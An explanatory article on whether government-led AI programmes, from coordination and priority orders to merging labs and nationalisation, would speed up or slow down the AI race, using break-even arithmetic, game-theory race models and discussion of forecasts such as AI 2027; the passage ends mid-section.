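# Whether government-led AI programmes speed up or slow down a technological race, in the short run and the long run

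## Government-led AI programmes and how their effect on speed is measured

A government-led AI programme is an effort to develop artificial intelligence in which a state sets the goals, supplies the money or runs the organisation. Such programmes range from an office that helps companies share information to a state-owned laboratory that has absorbed its private competitors. Most of the debate concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that extends them. Supporters of a large programme tend to expect it to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, sooner than private companies would alone, or at least before a rival state does. Sceptics expect committees, security checks and the loss of competition to slow the work.

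The same programme can speed up AI progress at one time and slow it down at another. Merging laboratories might disrupt work for a year but later make up the lost time. A government that gives every company's chips to one team might see quick gains followed by years of slow progress. Any claim that a programme "speeds up AI" therefore needs to specify whose progress it refers to, over what period, and what would have happened without the programme.

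### Forms of programme, from least to most state control

Coordination leaves ownership, money and research plans with the companies. The state convenes developers, sets common goals or obtains promises, such as the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Coordination probably has little effect on pace, though permission to exchange results could prevent some duplicated work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call a world like the present one, in which government intervenes little, "Light-Touch". They contrast it with a "US National Project", in which the American government itself races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. The forms below fall between these two.

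In grant and shared-facility programmes, the state pays for research or opens its laboratories and computers to outsiders. One example is the American Genesis Mission, which links the Department of Energy's laboratories with companies and universities. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also pledged more than $2.4 billion to it, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026). Frontier developers continue their work largely unchanged under such a programme. It can slow them only through crowding out, by bidding away researchers and chips they would have used.

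Purchasing and priority orders give the state more leverage. A government can sign contracts for years ahead, which lets a supplier build capacity it would not otherwise risk building. It can also require suppliers to fill its orders first. In the United States the main instrument for this is the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in wartime. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to make the Act a general tool of economic intervention. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, count more than 100 uses during the COVID-19 pandemic. A priority order moves one buyer ahead of the others but does not by itself increase the supply of chips, so it advances the national frontier only if the favoured buyer makes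 better use of them than the buyers it displaces.

In a public-private project, government and companies run a joint organisation. This might resemble the American defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, where the firm stays private but the department decides what it builds. The government can also own part of a company. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that President Trump, like Senator Bernie Sanders, was open to partial public ownership of AI companies. By then the government already held stakes in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of 41, including the chipmaker Intel, of which the government owns about 10%. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts 14 of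 43 announced deals in semiconductors.

These holdings are weaker evidence about pace than their number suggests. The government's tenth of Intel gains and loses value with the share price, but Intel's managers still set the speed of the work unless the government uses its stake to decide what Intel makes and for whom.

Consolidation merges several developers, or their staff and computing power, into one project. In a milder version, called compute pooling, the companies survive but one project can use their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems). Nobody has worked out how to do this with unwilling participants. One of Barnett and Scher's open research questions is how a central American project could bring in other developers, at home or abroad.

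Nationalisation is the fullest form of government involvement, since the state owns the companies and employs their staff. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, openly argues for it because he believes the companies are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security services, not because of how fast they work.

This ordering ranks the forms only by how much control the government has, and more control need not mean a larger effect on speed. A government could nationalise a laboratory, leave its staff and plans alone, and barely change its pace. A priority order that gave one company the next year's supply of chips could change the frontier within months. A large programme would almost certainly combine several forms.

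### Where the question came from

The current debate dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. *IV. The Project*, the part about the state, forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought literal nationalisation possible but expected something closer to defence contracting or a joint venture. He called the claim descriptive, but he plainly favoured the project too, chiefly because he thought no private company could keep its secrets from Chinese intelligence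 or be trusted with sole command of superintelligence. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it had been at the start of the atomic bomb effort. He argued that if the project was inevitable, it would be better to start earlier, because tightening security and getting a merged laboratory working would take a couple of years.

That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, put the idea first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve it. The specific actions it proposed were more modest than the name suggests, and would not merge any companies. It recommended that Congress give the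 executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

The label has since been used beyond the original proposal. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and criticises the nuclear analogy for misdirecting policy. A practical problem is that people use the same label for different programmes. For Berg and Ho, an AI Manhattan Project has three features: the government initiates it, it consolidates private resources, and its spending on compute, as a share of national income, is comparable to that of the Manhattan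 Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. The Commission's two measures meet only part of that description, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on speed.

Several of Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that credits him with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the American defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and systems that outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The government project he forecast, a merged laboratory at a secure site, has not appeared. Its window runs to 2028, so the forecast has not failed, but federal policy in 2026 did not point clearly towards it. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, the White House's science strategy that summer instructed agencies to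 spend where they could "complement rather than compete with" private investment, and dropped data centres from the list of critical technologies. Buying shares in chip companies is a form of government involvement, but a much smaller one than running such a laboratory.

Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund. In its November 2026 letter, he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). In the passages quoted by the press, he mostly treats government as something that could slow AI down. He expects AI "geniuses" by 2028 "barring a regulatory ban" (Mint, *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*). He also thinks Anthropic's annual revenue rate could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, but $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions (Hindustan Times, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s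 letter is wacky—and important*). Revenue is a loose proxy for capability, since a restricted company might keep improving models it cannot sell.

### Three quantities that people confuse

A government programme to reach a milestone such as AGI could change when its own country reaches the milestone, when anyone in the world first reaches it, and how far the country leads its nearest rival. These three can move in different directions, but people often say "faster" without specifying which they mean.

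In this example, the home country reaches the milestone in month H and its only serious rival reaches it in month R. The world reaches it in the earlier of those two months, and the home country's lead is R − H months. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Home country (H) | Rival (R) | World | Home lead (R − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | month 24 | month 30 | month 24 | 6 months |
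| Programme speeds up home work; rival answers with a larger effort | month 20 | month 23 | month 20 | 3 months |
| Programme slows home work; tighter security deprives the rival of stolen results | month 26 | month 36 | month 26 | 10 months |
| Programme slows home work badly; rival carries on as before | month 33 | month 30 | month 30 | −3 months |

A government that cares about national power might prefer the slower but more secure programme because that programme ends with a lead of ten months instead of three. Aschenbrenner's case for the project depends heavily on this possibility, since he thinks that without state-level security the private laboratories are handing their work to China anyway. Someone who wants more time to prepare for AGI would look at the world column. The badly slowed programme delays the home country by nine months but the world by only six, because the rival reaches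 AGI in month 30 regardless. As long as the rival's pace stays the same, a country cannot delay the world's frontier by more than its own lead.

All of these are comparisons with what would have happened without the programme. Comparing the pace before and after the programme starts can mislead, because the pace of private AI development also changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with about 80% of the acceleration coming from AI assistance in research. The figure appears in a report for Tencent Tech by 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. If a national project took over at that point and ran at 1.5 times the earlier rate, a before-and-after comparison would show a 50% speed-up. But the project would be about a fifth slower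 than companies that would have continued at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

The counterfactual for the country's own date is therefore a forecast of what its companies would have done without the programme, including how much investors would have given them. The counterfactual for the world's date also requires a forecast of the rival's path. The counterfactual for the lead requires both paths and their effects on each other, which depend on how much the rival learns from the home country's publications, products and leaks, and on whether it would have launched its own programme anyway. If it would have, its later acceleration is not a response to the home programme and should not count against it. Even the present American lead is uncertain, and Barnett and Scher treat measuring it as an unsolved problem.

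### Two time patterns

For simplicity, one unit of progress is the amount the frontier would have advanced in one month without the programme, so the baseline rate is one unit per month. The rates that follow are illustrations, not estimates of any real programme.

Take first a programme that is slow at the start and faster later. It progresses at rate *a* for *D* months, with *a* below 1, and at rate *b* afterwards. By month *T* it has made *aD* + *b*(*T* − *D*) units of progress, while the baseline has made *T*. Setting the two equal gives the break-even date, at which the programme has caught up with the world that never had it:

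*T* = *D*(*b* − *a*) / (*b* − 1)

If a programme runs at half its normal speed for 12 months and at 1.25 times normal speed after that, it breaks even in month 36 (12 × 0.75 / 0.25). It reaches a milestone that was 24 months away 2.4 months late, because it makes only 6 months' worth of normal progress in the first year and needs another 14.4 months to cover the remaining 18. It reaches a milestone that was 48 months away in month 45.6, which is 2.4 months early.

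The formula works only if *b* exceeds 1, since a programme that never moves faster than the baseline never recovers its lost time. The result is also very sensitive to *b*, so small disagreements about how fast a mature programme would run lead to disagreements of years about when it would break even. If the later speed is 1.1 instead of 1.25, break-even moves from month 36 to month 72; at 1.5 it comes in month 24.

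The reverse pattern is fast at first and slower later. Suppose a programme yields a one-time gain of 12 months' progress and then runs at 0.8 times the baseline speed. Each month it loses 0.2 months of its lead over the baseline, so the lead is gone after 12 / 0.2, or 60 months.

| Milestone without a programme | Slow first, faster later | Fast first, slower later |
|---|---|---|
| month 24 | 2.4 months late | 9 months early |
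| month 36 | on time | 6 months early |
| month 48 | 2.4 months early | 3 months early |
| month 60 | 4.8 months early | on time |
| month 72 | 7.2 months early | 3 months late |

Whether a programme hastens or delays a milestone depends on how far away the milestone is. "Short run" and "long run" in this debate are best understood as before and after the break-even date, which may be two years off or six. Judging whether a programme would hasten AGI therefore requires estimating when AGI would otherwise arrive. If Aschenbrenner is right about 2028, AGI is one to two years away from December 2026, and a slow-first programme starting now at the rates above would delay it by roughly two and a half to five months. Other forecasters assign probability to a range of dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI when they published,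 but their median dates were somewhat later. For someone who gave AGI equal odds of arriving in month 24 or month 48, the slow-first programme would leave the average arrival date unchanged, because it would delay the early case by as much as it hastened the late one.

Suppose the home country starts six months ahead of a rival that progresses at the baseline rate throughout. During the programme's slow first year, the home country loses half a month of its lead every month, so the two are level by month 12. The home country then pulls ahead again and regains its six-month lead at month 36. A country that started with a shorter lead would fall behind for a while, even though its programme pays off in the end, and its rival might accomplish a good deal in that time.

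If the baseline is accelerating, the break-even date depends on what causes the acceleration. If it comes from AI systems doing research, as METR's estimate suggests most of it does at Anthropic, a programme that falls behind also has weaker AI systems to help it catch up. The break-even date then stays at month 36, as long as the programme multiplies whatever speed its current systems allow. If the acceleration comes from outside, for instance from chip factories that expand regardless of the programme's progress, the programme loses less in its slow year because the baseline rate is lowest then. If outside acceleration doubles the baseline rate every year, the same programme breaks even at month 24.

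A slow start would come mostly from reorganisation. Merged laboratories have to reconcile their software and choose between research plans, and some staff will leave. Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and limits on researchers' freedom to quit, all of which take time to set up and would deter some people. The offsetting gains arrive later because they depend on physical construction. Berg and Ho note that very large power plants have historically taken about five years to build, though they expect government backing to shorten that considerably. A slow period can also leave a compute overhang, a stock of chips that builds up while research lags and then speeds up later work.

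A government programme is most likely to speed up AI development at first where it redirects resources that already exist. The clearest case is pooling compute. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute would, with little other help, bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The chips can be pooled only once, so this gain would not repeat. Some of the gain may also be slow to produce better models, since developers have to run a sequence of smaller experiments before they can trust a very large training run. The later slowdown would come from lost competition, secrecy that keeps researchers from learning of each other's results, and private investors who see no reason to fund what the state has taken over. Rival states could slow progress further. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries hold back one another's AI projects through sabotage or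 the threat of it, and a single national project would be a conspicuous target.

A real programme would probably mix the two patterns, with both pooled chips and a disorganised first year. Adding a one-time gain of 3 months to the slow-first example moves its break-even date from month 36 to month 24.

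## Arguments about merging AI developers under government direction

No country has yet merged its frontier AI developers, so arguments for and against doing so rest mostly on reasoning about how such a project would work. Both sides point to specific ways a merger would change the speed of research. Some would cause a one-time gain or delay, and others would change the rate of progress for as long as the project lasts.

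| Channel | Direction | Once, or a change of rate | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pooling | faster | once, unless a shortage of compute holds back the research itself | within months |
| Shared findings | faster | once for the backlog, then a change of rate | from the first months |
| End to duplicated work | faster | rate | after the teams agree on one plan |
| Priority for power and chips | faster | rate at which compute grows | after a year or more |
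| Reorganisation | slower | once | first year or so |
| One management in place of several | slower | rate | from the merger on |
| Bureaucracy | slower | rate | builds up over time |
| Clearances and lost staff | slower | once for departures, rate for narrower recruiting | within months |
| Secrecy | slower | rate | from the start |
| Fewer independent research bets | slower | rate | late, when known methods run out |

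### Reasons to expect a faster project

The most straightforward gain from merging AI developers is pooled compute, which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss first in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act might already be enough to bring all AGI development into one project, because it lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of supplies.

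Merging AI developers gives the leading project a one-time gain in compute. A project that goes from 20% of the world's compute to 50% gets 2.5 times as much, or about one and a third doublings. After that, its compute grows only as fast as the country's total, so it stays one and a third doublings ahead of where the leading company would have been. If a laboratory's researchers are short of chips, however, a single transfer of chips might also increase the number of discoveries the laboratory makes every month, because researchers need chips for experiments and AI systems that do research need chips to run on.

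Pooling would also cut off revenue that helps pay for new data centres if the project took the chips that companies use to serve paying customers. The state would then have to replace the money or accept slower growth later.

Sharing findings and ending duplication each add a separate gain when laboratories merge. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three equal laboratories makes ten useful discoveries a year, and that five of the ten are ones all three make independently. Together they make 20 different discoveries, but each knows only its own ten. If they share everything, each knows all 20. If they also stop repeating one another's work and use the freed time equally well, they make 30. The merger also gives each laboratory a one-time gain from the others' backlog of unpublished results.

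Real gains would be smaller than that. Companies already learn much from one another's products, papers and former employees, and some duplication is useful, because a second team may avoid a mistake that made the first team's attempt at an idea fail. Merging would also speed up the frontier only if the project reinvested what it saved. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want to end the companies' "perpetually dueling training runs", but they would use the savings to reduce AI's resource use and environmental damage rather than to fund a bigger training run.

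Priority access to power and chips is the gain that takes longest to arrive. A state can waive permits for power stations and have chip factories fill one project's orders first, but the benefit comes only when the new sites open, and it lasts only while the state keeps building faster than the companies would have. A government could achieve some of this gain without a merger by speeding up permits for every developer. It could also achieve some of the gain from shared findings without a merger if it allowed competitors to exchange results.

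### Reasons to expect a slower one

Reorganisation causes a one-off delay, mostly in the first year, but the lasting losses come from how the single organisation is run afterwards. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions: whom to hire and promote, which experiments to run first, how to find the fault in a failing training run, how tidy to keep the code. Two teams with identical compute can therefore progress at very different speeds. When there are several companies, whichever makes these decisions best leads the field. A merged project has one management, which will probably be worse than the best of five, and no domestic competitor can overtake it if it is bad.

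Bureaucracy delays each decision through purchasing rules, audits and approvals. These delays probably grow as a project ages, since officials tend to add a rule after each failure and seldom remove one. A government can exempt a favoured project from many of these rules, so the delays depend partly on how much political protection the project has, and for how long.

Security clearances can shrink a project's workforce within months. In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast, Kokotajlo and colleagues have the leading American company get clearances for everyone who works on its models within two months. It sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect politics and some who sympathise with AI safety. They consider the loss only somewhat damaging, because AI systems already do most of the research by then. But they also suppose that removing all the humans a month later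 would halve the speed of research. A project that imposed clearances earlier, with less of its work automated, would lose more. Civil-service pay could also drive researchers away. Schneier and Sanders would set researchers' salaries in line with the civil service and let the dissatisfied go elsewhere. Some would leave, and the project would continue to recruit from a smaller pool.

Secrecy reduces the gain from sharing findings. A merger lets researchers from different companies share their work, but security officers restrict contact between the project and universities, and often between teams inside the project, so that one spy can't take everything. If the teams were as separate as the old companies had been, researchers would learn no more from their new colleagues than before and would lose contact with everyone outside. Secrecy slows the home country's progress from the first day,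 even if it slows a rival that relied on leaks still more.

The loss of independent research approaches is the last effect of a merger to appear. Suppose the next large advance needs a new idea, and each independent approach has a 20% chance of finding it in any given year. Five approaches together have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) and two have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²), so the average wait rises from about 1.5 years with five to 2.8 with two. A project that dropped three approaches could give the other two more compute, but each would need a yearly chance of 43% to make up the difference. A merged project could also run all five itself, but a single leadership with a single budget may back only the plan it believes in. Dropping the other approaches does little harm while progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, so a project could do well for years before anyone noticed the loss.

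### Whether the gains outweigh the losses

Hadshar and Davidson published their note in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, but they don't explore how the two would differ. Closing the weaker companies avoids having to combine several code bases, but it loses their unpublished findings unless the leader hires their staff.

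Hadshar and Davidson weigh the speed-up from compute against three things that could slow an American project: more bureaucracy, less innovation because there are fewer projects, and Chinese attempts to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. They don't estimate the size of any of these four effects, and they conclude that the net effect on American speed is unclear. They lean against centralising because it would concentrate power. Speed matters to their case mainly because it affects the lead over China, and a longer lead might allow a pause later.

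Several of their other points suggest that the difference between one project and several may be smaller than either side assumes. Teams inside a merged project could still compete with each other. Without a merger, companies might be under fairly strict regulation, which would make them slower than companies left alone. They also doubt that economics would reduce the industry to a single developer. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A single project would achieve the same result for less money, but competition might produce enough extra innovation to justify the second.

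Hadshar and Davidson also suggest an arrangement between the two extremes to limit the central project's power. The project would do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, and private companies would adapt the resulting models and sell access to them. This could also speed up development, because it would pool compute for the largest training runs while letting several companies try different ideas with the resulting models. The initial training would still rely on a single approach.

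John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the note had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralisation would probably slow the growth of AI capabilities massively. Davidson replied that the note did mention bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but conceded that it counted them only as points against centralising, because they might stop the lead over China from growing. For someone who wants more time to make AI safe, a large slowdown is a point in favour. Davidson called that view reasonable but didn't share it, because bureaucracy slows everything, including the work of reducing AI's risks, and he wanted that work to be competent and well chosen.

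Asked whether the Manhattan Project had been slow because it was centralised, Wentworth said no, because almost nobody in the West had been working towards a bomb before it began. The project sped things up by starting the work, and there was little to merge. His own example of centralisation was fusion research, though another participant thought fusion had centralised because it was hard, rather than the other way round. The distinction between starting research and merging existing research is a good one. It counts against optimistic analogies with the Manhattan Project, since private companies already do frontier AI research on a very large scale. It supports Wentworth's claim that merging slows research, but showing that it does so "massively" would require some measure of how much merged fields have slowed.

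A different critic made the argument about management quality and guessed that full consolidation would more likely slow AI down than speed it up. The note's side tentatively agreed, but said that a central project with far more compute could change the answer. So even people who began with the gain from pooling weren't confident that it was the larger effect.

### Pooling in a worked-out scenario

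*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows the consequences of pooling further than most of the arguments do, though as conjecture. In the scenario, China pools first. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the fictional American leader, OpenBrain. The Chinese government makes its companies share information and over the next year merges their best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to one protected site beside a nuclear power station.

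In the AI 2027 scenario, the American president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, warn in February 2027 that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only adds security requirements. By August, officials have a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In the more cautious of the scenario's two endings, the United States combines its leading AI projects.

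In the AI 2027 scenario, pooling does not win China the race. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of the country's compute, but that is only a tenth of the world's, and DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace. The gap between them has shrunk from six months to two, helped by the theft of an OpenBrain model in February, but it has grown when measured in research. In 2026 AI assistance makes OpenBrain's work on better training methods about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so a six-month gap equals roughly nine months of ordinary research. By the summer of 2027 the multiplier has gone from 10 to 25, so a two-month gap equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research.

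*AI 2027* illustrates how the channels might interact, but it can't show which matters more. In the story, little goes wrong in the Chinese merger, and compute mostly determines the outcome. Someone who expected bureaucracy to slow a project by a third would have written a different story. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors did not predict full nationalisation, and compared the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners.

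Their views on timing have since moved in both directions. Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts shortened slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by more later in the year. Each revision changes how much time a merger would have to make up for any delay it caused at the start.

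The same group now wants governments to slow AI down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, sets out a plan in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the means as slower research, more transparency from the laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries, which is close to the opposite of merging developers. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary of the plan that each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check that it did, with no single world regulator. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, calls the joint regime with China the plan's linchpin, because in the scenario the American government has no control over events while the race continues.

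This isn't necessarily a change of mind about whether pooling works, because *AI 2027* was a forecast and the newer plan is a recommendation. Its authors said in 2025 that they did not endorse many of the choices their characters made in *AI 2027*. Comparing the two scenarios shows that every item on the "faster" side of the list depends on the government in charge wanting speed. A state with full control of its developers could also use that control to slow them down.

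### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Nationalisation became a mainstream subject in 2026, but many of the people arguing about it weren't arguing about speed. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Nothing in the article indicates that by "better" he meant faster. In the same article Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, makes a political prediction, warning that an industry which threatens white-collar jobs and snubs the military is inviting nationalisation.

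Ackerman argues for nationalisation on grounds of sovereignty, not pace. He would use the Defense Production Act and pay the owners nothing, whereas France paid for the companies it took over in the 1980s. His proposal would still affect pace. Investors would probably stop funding new data centres once confiscation without payment looked likely, so development could slow before the proposal became law. A government that promised full compensation would avoid much of this slowdown.

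In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that rival firms in a market discover which ideas work, and that nationalisation would replace this process with political decisions and stagnate markets. This is the channel of lost independent bets, which would lower the rate of progress and matter most in the long run. Thierer says little about how soon the slowdown would appear, and his argument does not account for pooled compute. He also applies it too broadly, to both "hard" nationalisation and minority shareholdings, although a shareholder with no say over research leaves the number of bets unchanged.

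Even a government shareholding might make AI companies more cautious. Michael Bloomberg argues in *Government AI is a terrible idea* that the more taxpayers' money is at stake, the more companies will prefer politically safe decisions to risks with potentially huge returns. This is plausible if the stake is large and Congress is attentive, but less plausible for the idea OpenAI has discussed, in which each leading developer would put 5% of its equity into a public fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* values OpenAI's share at about $42.6 billion. Such a fund would own valuable shares but would not merge the developers. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun gradually, through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation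 of compute. Of these, the allocation of compute comes closest to what a merger would do.

Schneier and Sanders come closest to proposing a deliberately slower programme. They would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories, limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, and give up AGI as the goal. But they propose this only if the companies fail in the financial markets, in which case even a slow public laboratory would make faster progress than one that had closed. The same plan would almost certainly slow progress at the frontier if it were carried out while investors were still willing to pay for larger models.

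### How the answer depends on sizes

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would gain about a year of progress. If reorganisation loses six months of progress, the project is then six months ahead, and whether it reaches AGI sooner depends on how fast it runs afterwards. If AGI was 24 months away without the project, 18 months of progress at normal speed remain. At 90% of normal speed, the project reaches AGI in month 20, four months early. At 75% it gets there in month 24, the same as without the project, and at 60% it is six months late. If AGI was 48 months away, the project has to maintain at least 87.5% of normal speed to avoid a delay.

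Two people can therefore agree on the direction and timing of every channel in the list and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks bureaucracy slows a project by 10% and the other thinks it slows it by 40%. Small losses also compound. If bureaucracy, secrecy and a narrower choice of staff each reduced speed by 10%, the project would run at about 73% of normal speed and would be late for a milestone two years away.

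## Models of races between companies

A merged project's speed depends partly on how fast its managers want to go. A company with rivals may hurry because it fears coming second, and merging the rivals pools their chips but also removes that fear. Economists study this with game theory. They write down what each developer gains and loses from speed, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change while the others keep theirs.

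Later papers that model the AI race usually cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and competition is strong enough to matter, doubling the number of teams halves the level of caution. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the winner's AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their model doesn't include calendar time, so it gives no estimate of how many months a merger would delay or hasten the arrival of AI.

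### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, include arrival times in their model of the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, the model assumes that firms think being first is enormously valuable and that badly built AGI could be a catastrophe for everyone.

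Their main result is that if more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end badly. Consolidation without new money should have the opposite effect and slow the industry down.

A much simpler game, with invented payoffs, shows why. Each of *n* equal firms spends a fraction *a* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is *a*. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. In equilibrium, each firm spends *a* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1) on speed.

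| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

If progress is proportional to spending on speed, cutting the number of firms from three to two makes AGI take a quarter longer. Cutting it from five to four makes little difference, because firms with many rivals already spend nearly as much on speed as they ever would. A single firm spends nothing on speed, but only because AGI in this model is worth no more if it comes earlier, whereas a real monopolist would have some reason to hurry.

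The payoffs also turn negative as firms are added. With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet none wants to drop out. A firm that left would still face a 25% chance that one of the other three caused a catastrophe, and would give up its own chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model, above which firms race towards an AGI they expect to be bad for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or postpone. For some parameter values, competition pushes firms to invest as fast as possible in a project they expect to lose money on.

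The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical size. Giving every firm more resources brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, however many firms there are. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda concludes that policy should limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Limiting the number of competitors delays AGI, while supporting the remaining firms brings it forward. In the simple game, two firms would together need 25% more resources than three firms had in total to reach AGI equally early.

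The game also leaves out the gain from pooling compute, because it only adds up the firms' efforts. A merger could slow the industry by weakening the incentive to hurry, but it could also speed it up by making larger training runs possible. A model of incentives alone can't show which effect is larger.

### A cautious public competitor

A government could also enter the race without merging any companies. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model, a government project designed to put safety before speed can make private firms more cautious too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include such a project among the policies that can improve welfare, but only "in some environments".

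In the simple game, firms respond to a rival's restraint. If one of two firms commits to spending 10% of its resources on speed, and the other believes it, the other's best response is to cut its own share from 20% to about 16%. A public project is different because it can add a competitor. Suppose it has the same resources as each private firm, works equally well, and spends only 10% on speed. If it joins a race between two firms, they speed up slightly, from 20% to 22%. If it replaces a third private firm, the other two slow down, from 25% to 22%.

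The result also depends on how the private firms would fare if the government won. A firm that expects to license the government's system, or just to stay in business, has less reason to fear losing. In this game, the two firms slow down if a safe public win is worth more than a third as much to each of them as its own win. If it's worth half as much, they slow from 20% to about 19%.

AGI could still arrive earlier even though both private firms have become more careful, because the public project adds its own resources and total spending on speed rises by about a fifth. If the government instead took those resources from the two firms, for instance by claiming some of their chips through priority orders, total spending on speed would fall by about a fifth. Whether a cautious public project slows the race therefore depends largely on whether its chips add to the firms' chips or are taken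 from them. If the firms think the project has no real chance of winning, because it is badly run or starts too late, they have little reason to react to it.

### How much delay a lab will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the length of the race in months. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each AI company, or lab, chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It spends a further 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

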